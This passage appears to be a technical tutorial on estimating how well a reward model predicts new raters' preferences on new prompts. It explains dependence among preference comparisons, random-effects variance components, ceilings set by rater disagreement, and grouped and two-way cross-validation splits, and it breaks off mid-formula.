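# Estimating how well a reward model predicts new raters' preferences on new prompts

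## Reward models, preference data and why comparisons are not independent

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's response to a prompt, which is the text a person sends to the language model. The score represents how much people would like the response. Developers train reward models on human preferences. In each comparison, a rater (also called an annotator, labeller or user) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. Training adjusts the reward model until the chosen responses tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

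Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model further so that its responses earn high scores. In the last step the reward model replaces the raters, who could never read all the responses that training produces. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system of this kind, for which about 40 contractors were hired. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts, and the final step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

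A reward model is useful only so far as it predicts the preferences of people who did not help train it, on prompts it was not trained on. Its generalisation error is its expected loss on comparisons from a stated population of raters and prompts. A simple way to estimate this error is to set some comparisons aside, count how many the reward model predicts wrongly, and attach a standard error. This method assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is usually false for preference data. As a result, the estimated error can be too low and the standard error too small.

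### Scores, choice probabilities and losses

Most reward models are language models with a small addition. A linear layer reads the network's internal state at the end of the response and returns a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge picks A over B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Strengths must be positive, whereas a network's output can be any number, so the usual step is to write p = exp(r). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) then gives

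P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.50. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Lambert points out that only differences matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 4 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with another score.

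The formula has no term for the rater, so a reward model of this form is a pooled reward model, which gives a response the same score for every rater. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, observe that such a model in effect predicts the average opinion of the population. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer the other, even the best single prediction is wrong for 49 per cent of them. An adaptive reward model, which adjusts to a rater using a few of that rater's own comparisons, can in principle do better.

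Accuracy and log loss are common measures of predictive success. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response has the higher score, and the error rate is one minus accuracy. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tied score as half a success. Log loss, which training minimises, is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. Unlike accuracy, log loss depends on the size of the score difference. A correct prediction has a log loss of 0.64 when the difference is 0.1, barely less than the 0.69 of a coin toss, and 0.05 when the difference is 3. If the rater chooses the other way at a difference of 3, the log loss is 3.05. A reward model's log loss can therefore worsen while its accuracy stays the same, if its wrong predictions grow more confident.

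### Cross-validation and the bootstrap for independent data

A reward model usually does better on its training comparisons than on new ones, so some comparisons should be held back for testing. Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small dataset. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst shuffles the comparisons, splits them into five equal parts, trains on four and measures the error rate on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The estimate is the average of the five error rates. It describes a model trained on four fifths of the data, and it averages over five slightly different models. If the comparisons are independent, neither point matters much, because a comparison in the test set is no more related to the training data than one collected next month.

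The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of an estimate. With a thousand test sets, an analyst could compute the error rate on each and see how much the results vary. The bootstrap imitates this with a single test set. The analyst draws n comparisons at random with replacement from the n in the test set, so that some appear more than once and about 37 per cent do not appear at all, then computes the error rate on the draw and repeats the process a thousand times or so. The standard deviation of the results is the bootstrap standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95 per cent interval. With 2,000 independent comparisons and an error rate of 0.30, the standard error is about 0.010, which matches the textbook formula √(0.30 × 0.70 / 2,000). Resampling single comparisons in this way is called the naive bootstrap. It imitates a new round of data collection only if each new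 comparison would come from a new person with a new prompt, and few people collect preferences that way.

### Where the dependence comes from

Two comparisons are dependent here if an error on one changes the odds of an error on the other. The most obvious source of dependence is the rater. In MultiPref, a public preference dataset, 227 raters supplied four judgements on each of 10,461 pairs of responses, or about 184 judgements per person. If a pooled reward model gives longer answers higher scores, a rater who likes short answers will contradict it repeatedly, and those errors will all have the same cause.

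Such tastes are common in the data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found opposed preferences on about 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and classified a sample of them by cause. Length was a factor in 38 per cent of the sampled MultiPref disagreements, and outright errors in a response were a factor in 14 per cent. Because they classified each disagreement separately, the results do not show how consistently a person prefers short answers across prompts.

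Barreto and colleagues model data collection as drawing m raters and then n prompts for each rater, so the resulting comparisons are not independent and identically distributed. They split the variance of the loss into the average variance within raters and the variance between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the effect of the within-rater variance. Their bound on the gap between the sample loss and the generalisation loss levels off at a constant as n grows with m fixed, and falls to zero only as m grows.

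Comparisons that share a prompt are also dependent. When four raters judge the same two responses, a pooled reward model makes a single prediction for all four. If the raters are unanimous, it gets either all four right or all four wrong. A vague prompt can also make a reward model do badly whoever is judging, and Zhang and colleagues traced 20 per cent of the MultiPref disagreements to prompts that allow more than one reading. Datasets commonly have several raters per item. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of general, technical, coding and multilingual prompts, has three to five independent raters per sample. It also excludes samples on which even the three closest judgements lay more than 2 points apart. The remaining judgements are more alike within each sample, which makes the errors on a sample more strongly correlated.

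Ranking more responses adds comparisons faster than it adds information. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to rank between 4 and 9 responses at a time, which yields 6 pairs for 4 responses and 36 for 9. Many of these pairs follow from others, since a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. And if the reward model scores one of nine responses far too low, it can wrongly predict all eight pairs that include that response. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass because each response appeared repeatedly. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training item prevented this and improved accuracy and log loss on validation data.

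Comparisons from different turns of a conversation are related in a similar way. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which covers conversations on values and controversial subjects, participants wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four responses from different language models. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses to rate at each later turn. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns. All the comparisons in one conversation share a participant, a subject and a growing amount of earlier text, and those after the first turn also share the language model that wrote the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* avoided this by collecting a judgement on only the last turn of each conversation.

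Near-duplicate prompts are harder to spot because they have different identifiers. PRISM participants chose their own subjects, yet Kirk and colleagues found clusters of prompts with nearly the same meaning. Seven religious and seven irreligious people contributed to one cluster around "Does God exist?" Commercial services also receive near-duplicates, because a customer may send the same template many times with small changes. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt and accepted at most 200 prompts from any one customer. Checking for shared openings would miss two differently worded questions about God.

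### Crossed and nested designs

How well an analyst can separate these sources depends on how prompts are assigned to raters. In a crossed design, several raters judge the same prompts and each rater judges several prompts. In a nested design, only one rater judges each prompt.

MultiPref is crossed. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 10,461 pairs of responses on 5,323 different prompts, or about two pairs per prompt. Each pair has four judgements, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Roughly a quarter of the 41,844 judgements are ties, which express no choice and drop out of an analysis of comparisons. The crossing is sparse. A full table of 227 raters by 5,323 prompts would have 1.2 million cells, and the judgements fill at most 3.5 per cent of them. Even so, most prompts have several raters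 and the average rater has many prompts, so an analyst can examine whether an error goes with the person or with the prompt.

PRISM's ratings are nested within conversations, and its conversations within participants. The 1,500 participants come from 75 countries, and those who continued after the opening survey held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The instructions asked each person for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Participants wrote their own prompts, so apart from the near-duplicates, only one person judged the responses to each prompt. They rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100, so researchers have to construct comparisons from the scores. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided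 Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, took every possible pair of responses within a turn and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10 per cent. After further filters for prompts on which personal taste could matter, they had 16,705 pairs from 723 people and 3,897 conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) builds on the dataset for experiments with personalised language models.

Prompts in PRISM are nested within participants, so no second person answered the same prompts. If a reward model does badly for one participant, it is therefore hard to tell from the data whether the cause is unusual taste or hard subjects. Taste and subject are also related in practice. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants talked more about elections and travel, and that women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Those regressions clustered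 standard errors by participant to allow for correlation among one person's conversations.

### A random-effects model of prediction errors

A simple statistical model puts the dependence into numbers. Let e_ij equal 1 if the reward model wrongly predicts the choice of rater i on prompt j, and 0 if it predicts the choice correctly. Then write

e_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + ε_ij.

Here μ is the reward model's error rate in the whole population of raters and prompts. The term a_i is its error rate for rater i, averaged over prompts, minus μ. Similarly, b_j is its error rate for prompt j, averaged over raters, minus μ, and ε_ij is the remainder. Statisticians call a_i and b_j random effects because they treat the raters and prompts in the data as a sample from a larger population. The terms a_i, b_j and ε_ij each average zero, and they are uncorrelated with one another if raters and prompts are sampled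 independently. All of this applies to one fixed reward model, since a retrained one would have different errors and therefore different values of a_i and b_j.

The remainder combines the interaction between rater and prompt with chance in the single choice. Even if a rater and a prompt are each easy to predict in general, the rater may hold an unexpected view on that prompt. The same person might also choose differently on another day. Separating the interaction from chance would take repeated judgements by the same rater on the same prompt, which most datasets lack. When one rater supplies several comparisons on one prompt, as with the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses, their remainders are correlated and the model needs a further term. In a nested design, the interaction also merges with b_j, because only one rater judges each prompt.

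The variances of the three terms, σ_a², σ_b² and σ_ε², are the variance components for raters, prompts and the remainder. Their sum is the variance of a single e_ij. Since e_ij can only be 0 or 1, that sum must equal μ(1 − μ). The errors on two comparisons with a common rater but different prompts have covariance σ_a². With a common prompt but different raters the covariance is σ_b², and with neither in common it is zero. Dividing by the total variance turns a covariance into a correlation, the intraclass correlation:

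- for raters, σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_b² + σ_ε²)
- for prompts, σ_b² / (σ_a² + σ_b² + σ_ε²)

For the error rate, Barreto and colleagues' within-rater variance corresponds to σ_b² and σ_ε² together. They have no separate term for prompts because each rater in their account receives a new set of prompts.

### The running example

The following example is constructed. Its numbers come from no dataset and serve only to make later calculations concrete.

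| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Error rate μ | 0.30 |
| Variance component for raters, σ_a² | 0.006 |
| Variance component for prompts, σ_b² | 0.024 |
| Variance component for the remainder, σ_ε² | 0.18 |
| Total variance, 0.30 × 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Raters in the test set | 50 |
| Prompts in the test set | 400 |
| Comparisons in the test set | 2,000 |
| Comparisons per rater | 40 |
| Comparisons per prompt | 5 |

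The design is crossed and, like MultiPref, sparse. The 50 raters and 400 prompts make 20,000 possible rater-prompt combinations, and the test set includes one in ten of them. No rater judges the same prompt twice.

The standard deviation of the rater effect is √0.006, or about 0.08, so the reward model's error rate is about 0.22 for a rater one standard deviation below the mean error rate and 0.38 for a rater one standard deviation above it. The standard deviation of the prompt effect is about 0.15, which gives error rates of 0.15 and 0.45 for prompts at the same distances from the mean. The intraclass correlation is 0.029 for raters and 0.114 for prompts.

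These correlations are small, but they matter because many pairs of comparisons share a rater or a prompt. If the reward model makes an error on one comparison, the probability of an error on an unrelated comparison is 0.30. The probability is 0.32 for another comparison by the same rater and 0.38 for another rater's comparison on the same prompt. Each rater's 40 comparisons form 780 pairs, so the 50 raters contribute 39,000 pairs, and the 400 prompts add another 4,000. The naive standard error of 0.010 is calculated as if all 43,000 pairs were uncorrelated.

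## Deciding which error to estimate

A reward model's generalisation error depends on which raters and prompts form the population, what the model has to predict and how much each comparison counts, so the analyst should settle these points before dividing the data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) warn in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial with mostly medical examples, that repeated cross-validation can give a stable estimate of the wrong quantity. If recordings from the same patients appear in both the training and the test data, repetition gives a steadier estimate of performance on known patients, which may be far too optimistic for new ones.

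### Known and new raters, known and new prompts

A rater is known if the training data include some of that person's comparisons. A prompt is known if the training data include comparisons on it, whether of the same responses or of others. Raters and prompts can each be known or new, which gives four possible targets, each suited to a different use.

| | Known prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
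| **Known raters** | Filling gaps in a partly labelled dataset, by predicting how a contractor would have judged prompts that only colleagues saw | Standing in for a fixed panel of experts on next month's prompts (intra-user generalisation) |
| **New raters** | Choosing answers to a fixed list of questions, such as a bank's help page, for future customers | Training a public chatbot (inter-user generalisation) |

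The terms in the right-hand column come from Barreto and colleagues. They define intra-user generalisation as minimising the expected loss for the raters who supplied the training data, and inter-user generalisation as minimising it for the whole population of users. In both cases the prompts are fresh draws from the population of prompts. The whole population of users includes the training raters, but they are a negligible share of millions of users. Barreto and colleagues add that a pooled reward model achieves neither kind of generalisation, because its predictions don't depend on who the user is. An analyst can still estimate the model's expected loss for either group.

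*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2020) explains why prediction error differs between known and new clusters. In the paper's simplest model, all outcomes in a cluster share a random effect. Training on a cluster helps estimate its effect, which improves later predictions for that cluster but not for others. In preference data, raters and prompts both form clusters. An adaptive reward model can learn that a particular rater likes short answers. Even a pooled reward model can learn what people wanted from a particular prompt, and with few raters its scores will also be biased towards those raters' tastes.

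Which reward model looks better can depend on which error is estimated. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on held-out conversations from PRISM. PAL, an adaptive method, correctly predicted 70.8 per cent of known raters' choices, compared with 64.0 per cent for a pooled reward model. For new raters, PAL's accuracy was 59.0 per cent and the pooled model's was 61.0 per cent. A developer serving the original participants would therefore choose PAL over the pooled model, but one serving the public would have no reason to.

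Most developers need the error for new raters. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* about small clusters such as households, where predictions are needed much more often for new clusters than for known ones. A random split leaves most raters and prompts known, so it usually estimates the error in the top left cell of the table, which few developers need.

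### How much an adaptive model learns first

An adaptive reward model's error on a new rater depends on how many of that rater's comparisons it receives before the test. The definition of the target error must therefore include k, the number of comparisons each new rater supplies beforehand.

Published values of k differ widely. Barreto and colleagues used 10, 30 or 50 comparisons in different experiments. With 10 comparisons from each of 500 simulated users, their model predicted about 70 per cent of the users' other choices, and accuracy generally rose a little with more comparisons. Bose and colleagues gave their models 9 comparisons per new user in one dataset, 50 in another and an average of 3.9 in PRISM. All of these experiments report accuracy on new users, but accuracy after 50 comparisons is little help in predicting performance in an application whose users make only four.

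The analyst must keep the k comparisons out of the test set, since the model has already fitted them. Measuring the error at k = 0 is also useful, because every user starts with no comparisons.

### Individual choices and majority labels

When several raters judge the same pair of responses, the analyst can test the reward model against each person's choice or against the majority, and the results can differ a great deal. Suppose 80 per cent of the population prefers response A to response B. A reward model that gives A the higher score will agree with 80 per cent of individual raters, but it will agree with the majority of a random panel of five about 94 per cent of the time. With larger panels, that figure approaches 100 per cent.

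Individual choices are the natural target if the aim is to please users, because people who disagree with the majority are users too. Majority labels make more sense when raters are applying a shared criterion, such as whether a response contains a factual error, and most disagreement comes from mistakes. Either way, accuracy against majority labels does not estimate the share of people whose choices the model predicts.

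The same decision arises in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained on majority votes with others trained on soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each response. Majority votes discard the difference between a narrow win and a unanimous one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) claims that no reward model trained on aggregated preferences can tell unanimous cases from evenly split ones. That seems too strong for a model trained on individual choices. Such a model minimizes its log loss by scoring the two responses almost equally when raters split evenly and far apart when they are unanimous, so its scores can distinguish the two cases. However, almost equal scores could also mean that the model has learned nothing about the pair, and the scores alone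 can't rule this out.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

If a share p of raters prefers one of two responses, a pooled reward model can be right at most max(p, 1 − p) of the time, by always predicting the more popular response. Barreto and colleagues describe this as a game in which the player picks a response before learning which user will judge it. If the player learns who the user is first, the highest expected success rate is the average over users of max(z, 1 − z), where z is the probability that a particular user prefers the first response. This is the maximum accuracy of an adaptive reward model, and it is never lower than the pooled model's maximum.

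If p = 0.8, the pooled ceiling is 0.80. The adaptive ceiling depends on why the choices differ. If four fifths of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, a model with full knowledge of each rater could reach 1. If every rater chooses A 80 per cent of the time, knowing the rater doesn't help and the ceiling stays at 0.80. Only repeated judgements by the same people would distinguish these cases.

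Researchers often take the agreement between two raters as the ceiling, but it is a different quantity. With p = 0.8, two random raters both choose A with probability 0.64 and both choose B with probability 0.04, so they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

When raters split 80 to 20 in favour of A, a reward model that always predicts A matches a random rater's choice 80 per cent of the time. Two random raters agree only 68 per cent of the time, because a rater takes the minority side one time in five and then agrees with another rater only 20 per cent of the time. Over many comparisons with this split, a reward model with an accuracy of 0.72 would beat the agreement between raters and still be 8 points below the ceiling of 0.80.

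Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) demonstrated this by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated raters labelled cases as positive or negative, and both had the same probability of labelling a given case positive. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels then predicted labels for 100 new cases. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on the positive cases, was 0.67 against the raters' labels, compared with 0.58 for the raters against each other. Because the two raters were statistically identical, the result also applies to one person labelling the cases twice, so a rater's consistency over time is not a ceiling either.

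Agreement is still informative. In the simulations it was correlated with the model's performance, and a model that lacked enough of the information behind the raters' judgements fell below it. Agreement also puts limits on the pooled ceiling for a whole dataset, which is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all pairs of responses. If two raters agree on a pair with average probability a, then

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

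For a single pair, the right-hand side equals max(p, 1 − p) exactly. Over many pairs, it is an upper limit on the average of max(p, 1 − p), because the square root is concave. With an average agreement of 0.70, the ceiling lies between 0.70 and 0.82. It is 0.82 if every pair divides raters about 82 to 18, and 0.70 if 40 per cent of pairs are unanimous and the rest are evenly split. Agreement equals the ceiling only when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split.

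The average share of raters on the majority side overestimates the ceiling when each pair has few raters. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences among AI-generated graphic designs from panels of five professional designers. It calculated a ceiling of 0.741 in this way and compared it with an accuracy of 0.611 for a model trained on the data. But five raters can never split evenly. If the population were divided exactly in half on every pair, the true ceiling would be 0.50, yet an average of 69 per cent of a five-person panel would be on the majority side by chance. The bias is much smaller for clear preferences. When 80 per cent of the population prefers one design, the expected share is 81 per cent. *TASTE* also compared its panels with purely random raters and found real agreement on all nine criteria, so the designers' choices were not just noise. The model may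 still have been closer to its true ceiling than the two figures suggest.

A low ceiling also makes it harder to tell good models from bad ones. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates that if labels are only 60 per cent certain, the expected accuracy of any classifier is about 60 per cent, and a score above 80 per cent on 100 or more cases is almost impossible. On contested comparisons, an excellent pooled reward model and a mediocre one may score similarly.

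In the running example, if the five raters on each prompt compare the same two responses, most of the reward model's 0.30 error rate comes from disagreement that a pooled model cannot remove. A better pooled model could improve on the current accuracy of 0.70 only on prompts where most raters contradict the current prediction. The prompts' error rates have a mean of 0.30 and a variance of 0.024, so there can be few such prompts. The possible gain is largest if the error rate is 0.75 on about a tenth of the prompts and 0.25 on the rest. Reversing the predictions on that tenth would raise accuracy by about 0.05, so no pooled reward model could exceed an accuracy of about 0.75 on this population.

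### Equal weight for comparisons, raters or prompts

An average error rate also depends on what it is averaged over. Suppose five raters test two reward models. Four supply 50 comparisons each, and the fifth supplies 300.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for each of the four raters with 50 comparisons | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Error rate for the rater with 300 comparisons | 0.50 | 0.30 |
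| Average over the 500 comparisons | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Average over the five raters | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Model B has the lower error rate if every comparison counts equally, but Model A has the lower error rate if every rater counts equally. The ranking changes because one rater with unusual tastes supplied 60 per cent of the comparisons. If the number of comparisons per rater were unrelated to the error rate, the two averages would differ only by chance. In the running example they are identical because every rater has 40 comparisons.

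Giving each comparison equal weight is reasonable if the people who supply the most data will also use the product the most. That may be true when the comparisons come from the product's own users, but it is rarely true of contractors, whose output depends on how many hours they work. With contractors, it is better to give each rater equal weight. Bose and colleagues weight users equally in training by dividing each user's total loss by their number of comparisons, and they define accuracy separately for each user.

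Weighting prompts equally is useful when some have many more comparisons than others. Without reweighting, a ranking of nine responses counts six times as much as a ranking of four, because it produces 36 pairs instead of 6. The number of pairs depends on how someone set up the task, not on how often users will send similar prompts.

### One trained model or an average over models

A retrained reward model would make different errors, so the analyst has to choose between estimating the error of the model at hand and estimating the average error of all the models that the same procedure would produce from training samples of the same size. Hornung and colleagues call the error of one fixed model its "prediction error" and reserve "generalisation error" for the average. But Barreto and colleagues use "generalisation loss" for a single fixed model.

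A developer who plans to use a particular reward model in RLHF needs to know that model's error. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another needs the average error of the models each method produces across training samples, since a single model may have done well because of a lucky sample. Hornung and colleagues note that practitioners are usually interested in the fixed model, whereas cross-validation is better suited to estimating the average because it trains a new model in each round. They expect the two errors to be similar.

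### What "new" covers

New raters and new prompts are fresh draws from the same populations as the raters and prompts in the data. Baygin and colleagues use "internal validation" for methods that reorganise a single dataset and "external validation" for testing a model on another population or setting. Holding out raters or prompts from a dataset is therefore internal validation.

The ten designers in TASTE represent a narrow population. All of them came through one professional network, reported between 4 and 10 years of experience and worked in English. Results for held-out designers would apply to other designers recruited the same way, but might not apply to the designers' clients, who may care less about typography.

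Responses also come from a population. Zhu and colleagues used images from four specific image generators, and a fifth generator might make mistakes that none of the designers had seen. In RLHF, the population of responses changes because training changes what the language model writes. Barreto and colleagues tested one such change by using their reward models to choose among 40 responses per prompt from a different source than the training responses. Simulated users still preferred the adaptive model's choices to the pooled model's, which is encouraging but doesn't show that either model's error rate stayed the same.

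Filtering a dataset also changes the population that its error rate describes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* leaves out samples with strong disagreement, so an error rate measured on it applies to prompts on which raters roughly agree. In one experiment that used existing reward models as simulated users, Barreto and colleagues instead removed every comparison on which two or fewer users disagreed with the majority. A pooled model has a lower maximum accuracy on the contested comparisons that remained, and an adaptive model has more room to improve.

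All these choices fit into one sentence. In the running example, the target is the expected error rate of this trained, pooled reward model on the individual choices of new raters on new prompts, from the same populations as the 50 raters and 400 prompts in the test set, with equal weight for each comparison. A general template, with the parts to fill in set in italics, is:

> The target is the expected *loss* of *this trained reward model, or the average model this procedure produces from N comparisons*. The model predicts *individual choices or majority labels* from *known or new* raters in *population*, given *k* comparisons from each rater. The prompts are *known or new* and come from *population*, and the responses come from *source*. Each *comparison, rater or prompt* has equal weight.

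## Splitting the data into training and test sets

The split determines which generalisation error the test set can measure. The target in the running example is the error for new raters on new prompts, so the training set must not contain any rater or prompt from the test set, which a random split of the comparisons does not ensure.

### Procedures for the four splits

All four procedures start from a file with a rater ID and a prompt ID for every comparison. The versions below set aside a fifth of the comparisons, prompts or raters.

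| Split | Procedure | Error it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Shuffle the comparisons and test on one in five. Train on the rest. | Known raters, known prompts |
| Prompt-grouped | List the distinct prompts, pick one in five at random and test on all their comparisons. Train on the rest. | Known raters, new prompts |
| Rater-grouped | List the distinct raters, pick one in five at random and test on all their comparisons. Train on the rest. | New raters, known prompts |
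| Two-way | Pick one in five raters and, separately, one in five prompts. Test on comparisons whose rater and prompt were both picked. Train on comparisons where neither was picked. Discard the rest. | New raters, new prompts |

The right-hand column assumes that each rater and each prompt has several comparisons. If every prompt has five comparisons and the split is random, a test comparison's prompt is absent from the training set only when the other four comparisons are also in the test set, which happens about 0.2 per cent of the time. With two comparisons per prompt, a fifth of the test comparisons have new prompts, so the measured error rate mixes the error rates for new prompts and for prompts in the training set. With one comparison per prompt, a random split is also a prompt-grouped split.

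For five-fold cross-validation, the five parts are groups of comparisons, prompts or raters. A two-way split needs groups of both raters and prompts.

### The two-way split in blocks

The comparisons can be arranged in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each prompt. The analyst divides the raters into K groups and the prompts into K groups, which splits the table into K² blocks. In each round, one block is the test set, and the training set is every comparison that shares neither a rater group nor a prompt group with that block. The remaining comparisons share one of the two and go unused in that round.

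If the comparisons are spread evenly, the test set is 1/K² of the data, the training set is (1 − 1/K)² and the unused part is 2(K − 1)/K².

| K | Test | Training | Discarded | Fits for all blocks | Fits for diagonal blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 44% | 44% | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 4% | 64% | 32% | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 1% | 81% | 18% | 100 | 10 |

The test set in the running example could be one block of a larger dataset of 250 raters, 2,000 prompts and 50,000 comparisons, split with K = 5. Each round would test on 2,000 comparisons, train on 32,000 and leave out 16,000.

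Running all 25 blocks tests every comparison once but requires training 25 reward models. Running only the diagonal blocks, which pair rater group 1 with prompt group 1, rater group 2 with prompt group 2, and so on, requires training five models and tests 10,000 of the 50,000 comparisons. Every rater and every prompt still belongs to exactly one test block, so no two test blocks share a rater or a prompt.

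An analyst who can fit the reward model only once can choose other proportions. Testing on 10 per cent of the comparisons requires holding out about 32 per cent of the raters and 32 per cent of the prompts, which leaves 47 per cent of the comparisons for training.

The comparisons left out of training are still useful for testing. Of the 16,000 in the example, 8,000 are choices by test raters on training prompts, which measure the error for new raters on known prompts. The other 8,000 are choices by training raters on test prompts, which measure the error for known raters on new prompts. If the analyst also holds back a random sample of the 32,000 training comparisons, a single fit gives all four errors, and differences between them can't come from differences in the training set. *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (Viljanen, Airola and Pahikkala, 2020) follows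 earlier work in recommending a separate test set for each of the four cases.

### Measured gaps in pair prediction

Biologists ran into this problem before reward model developers did, because much of their data also consists of pairs. A model may predict whether two proteins interact or how strongly a drug binds to a target protein, and the same proteins and drugs recur in many pairs. *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions* (Park and Marcotte, 2012) sorts test pairs of proteins into three classes. In class C1 both proteins also appear in the training data, in C2 only one does, and in C3 neither does.

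According to *SPRINT*, a paper on a program that predicts protein interactions, Park and Marcotte found that every method did much better on test pairs when both proteins were in the training data (C1) than when only one was (C2) or neither was (C3). Nearly all the datasets then used for cross-validation consisted almost entirely of C1 pairs, but in a large database of human protein interactions, only 19 per cent of pairs were C1, while 49 per cent were C2 and 32 per cent were C3. The error researchers reported therefore applied to about a fifth of the pairs they wanted to predict.

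The drop can be large. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* tested its method on Park and Marcotte's yeast data, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The method scored 0.82, 0.82, 0.62 and 0.61, apparently for ordinary cross-validation and then for C1, C2 and C3. If so, the score fell by 0.20 when one protein in a test pair was unfamiliar and by 0.21 when both were.

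Drugs and targets are a closer parallel to raters and prompts, because they are different kinds of thing and an analyst can hold out either. Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2014), in *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions*, ran all four splits on two datasets of binding strength. They measured success with the concordance index, the percentage of cases in which the model correctly ranks two drug-target pairs by binding strength, so guessing would score 50%.

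| Test pairs | 68 drugs and 442 targets | 1,421 drugs and 156 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Known drug, known target | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| New drug, known target | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| Known drug, new target | 86.1 | 66.6 |
| New drug, new target | 67.0 | 59.2 |

In the dataset with 68 drugs, the score was 38 points above chance on the random split but 17 points above chance for new drugs and new targets. New drugs were harder than new targets in this dataset, while new targets were harder in the dataset with 1,421 drugs. In both datasets, the model generalised worse to whichever had fewer examples. Most preference datasets have far fewer raters than prompts, so an adaptive reward model may generalise worse to new raters than to new prompts.

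Part of the drop in the bottom row, where both the drugs and the targets are new, may be due to less training data. Pahikkala and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the data for the first three rows, using five-fold cross-validation, but on only 44 per cent for the last row, using a two-way split with K = 3. The gaps between the first three rows don't have this problem. A random forest, which learns in a different way, also showed the same relative differences on the dataset with 68 drugs.

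These figures can't predict the size of the gap for a pooled reward model. The drug-target models used information about the similarity of drugs and of targets, so they could learn about both members of a pair, while a pooled reward model has no input for the rater. An adaptive model that stores a separate set of numbers for each rater is a better match. When Pahikkala and colleagues removed the information on drug similarity, predictions for new drugs fell to chance, because the model had only an identifier for each drug. A reward model that has only an identifier for each rater likewise has no information about a new rater until that person supplies some comparisons. Pahikkala, Stock and colleagues (2014), in *A two-step learning approach*, call prediction for two unfamiliar objects a "full cold start". They call it an "almost full cold start" when one object is new and the other has a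 few training examples, as with an adaptive reward model with a small k.

Researchers also use the block design in causal inference. Estimating the effect of a treatment often requires auxiliary models, such as one that predicts who receives the treatment. In cross-fitting, the analyst trains these models on some of the data and applies them to the rest, so that overfitting doesn't distort the estimated effect. In 2021, Chiang and colleagues proposed a version for data with two kinds of cluster. It uses K² folds and, like the two-way split, trains the models on data that share no cluster with the held-out block.

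### When cross-validation is biased

Cross-validation can be unbiased even when the data are correlated. Rabinowicz and Rosset gave a sufficient condition for squared error, and *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) showed that the same condition is sufficient for any loss. The condition is that each test comparison and its training set have the same joint distribution as a future comparison and that training set. The expected loss is then the same for both comparisons, because it averages the same function over the same distribution.

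A random split meets this condition when the aim is to fill gaps in a partly labelled dataset, but not when the raters and prompts will be new. In that case, future comparisons are independent of the training data, given the content of the prompt and responses, but the test comparisons are not.

Yuval and Rosset also derived the size of the bias. Let y be 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ be the model's prediction. Since y has only two possible values, any loss can take the form

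L(y, ŷ) = L₁(ŷ) − L₂(ŷ) × y,

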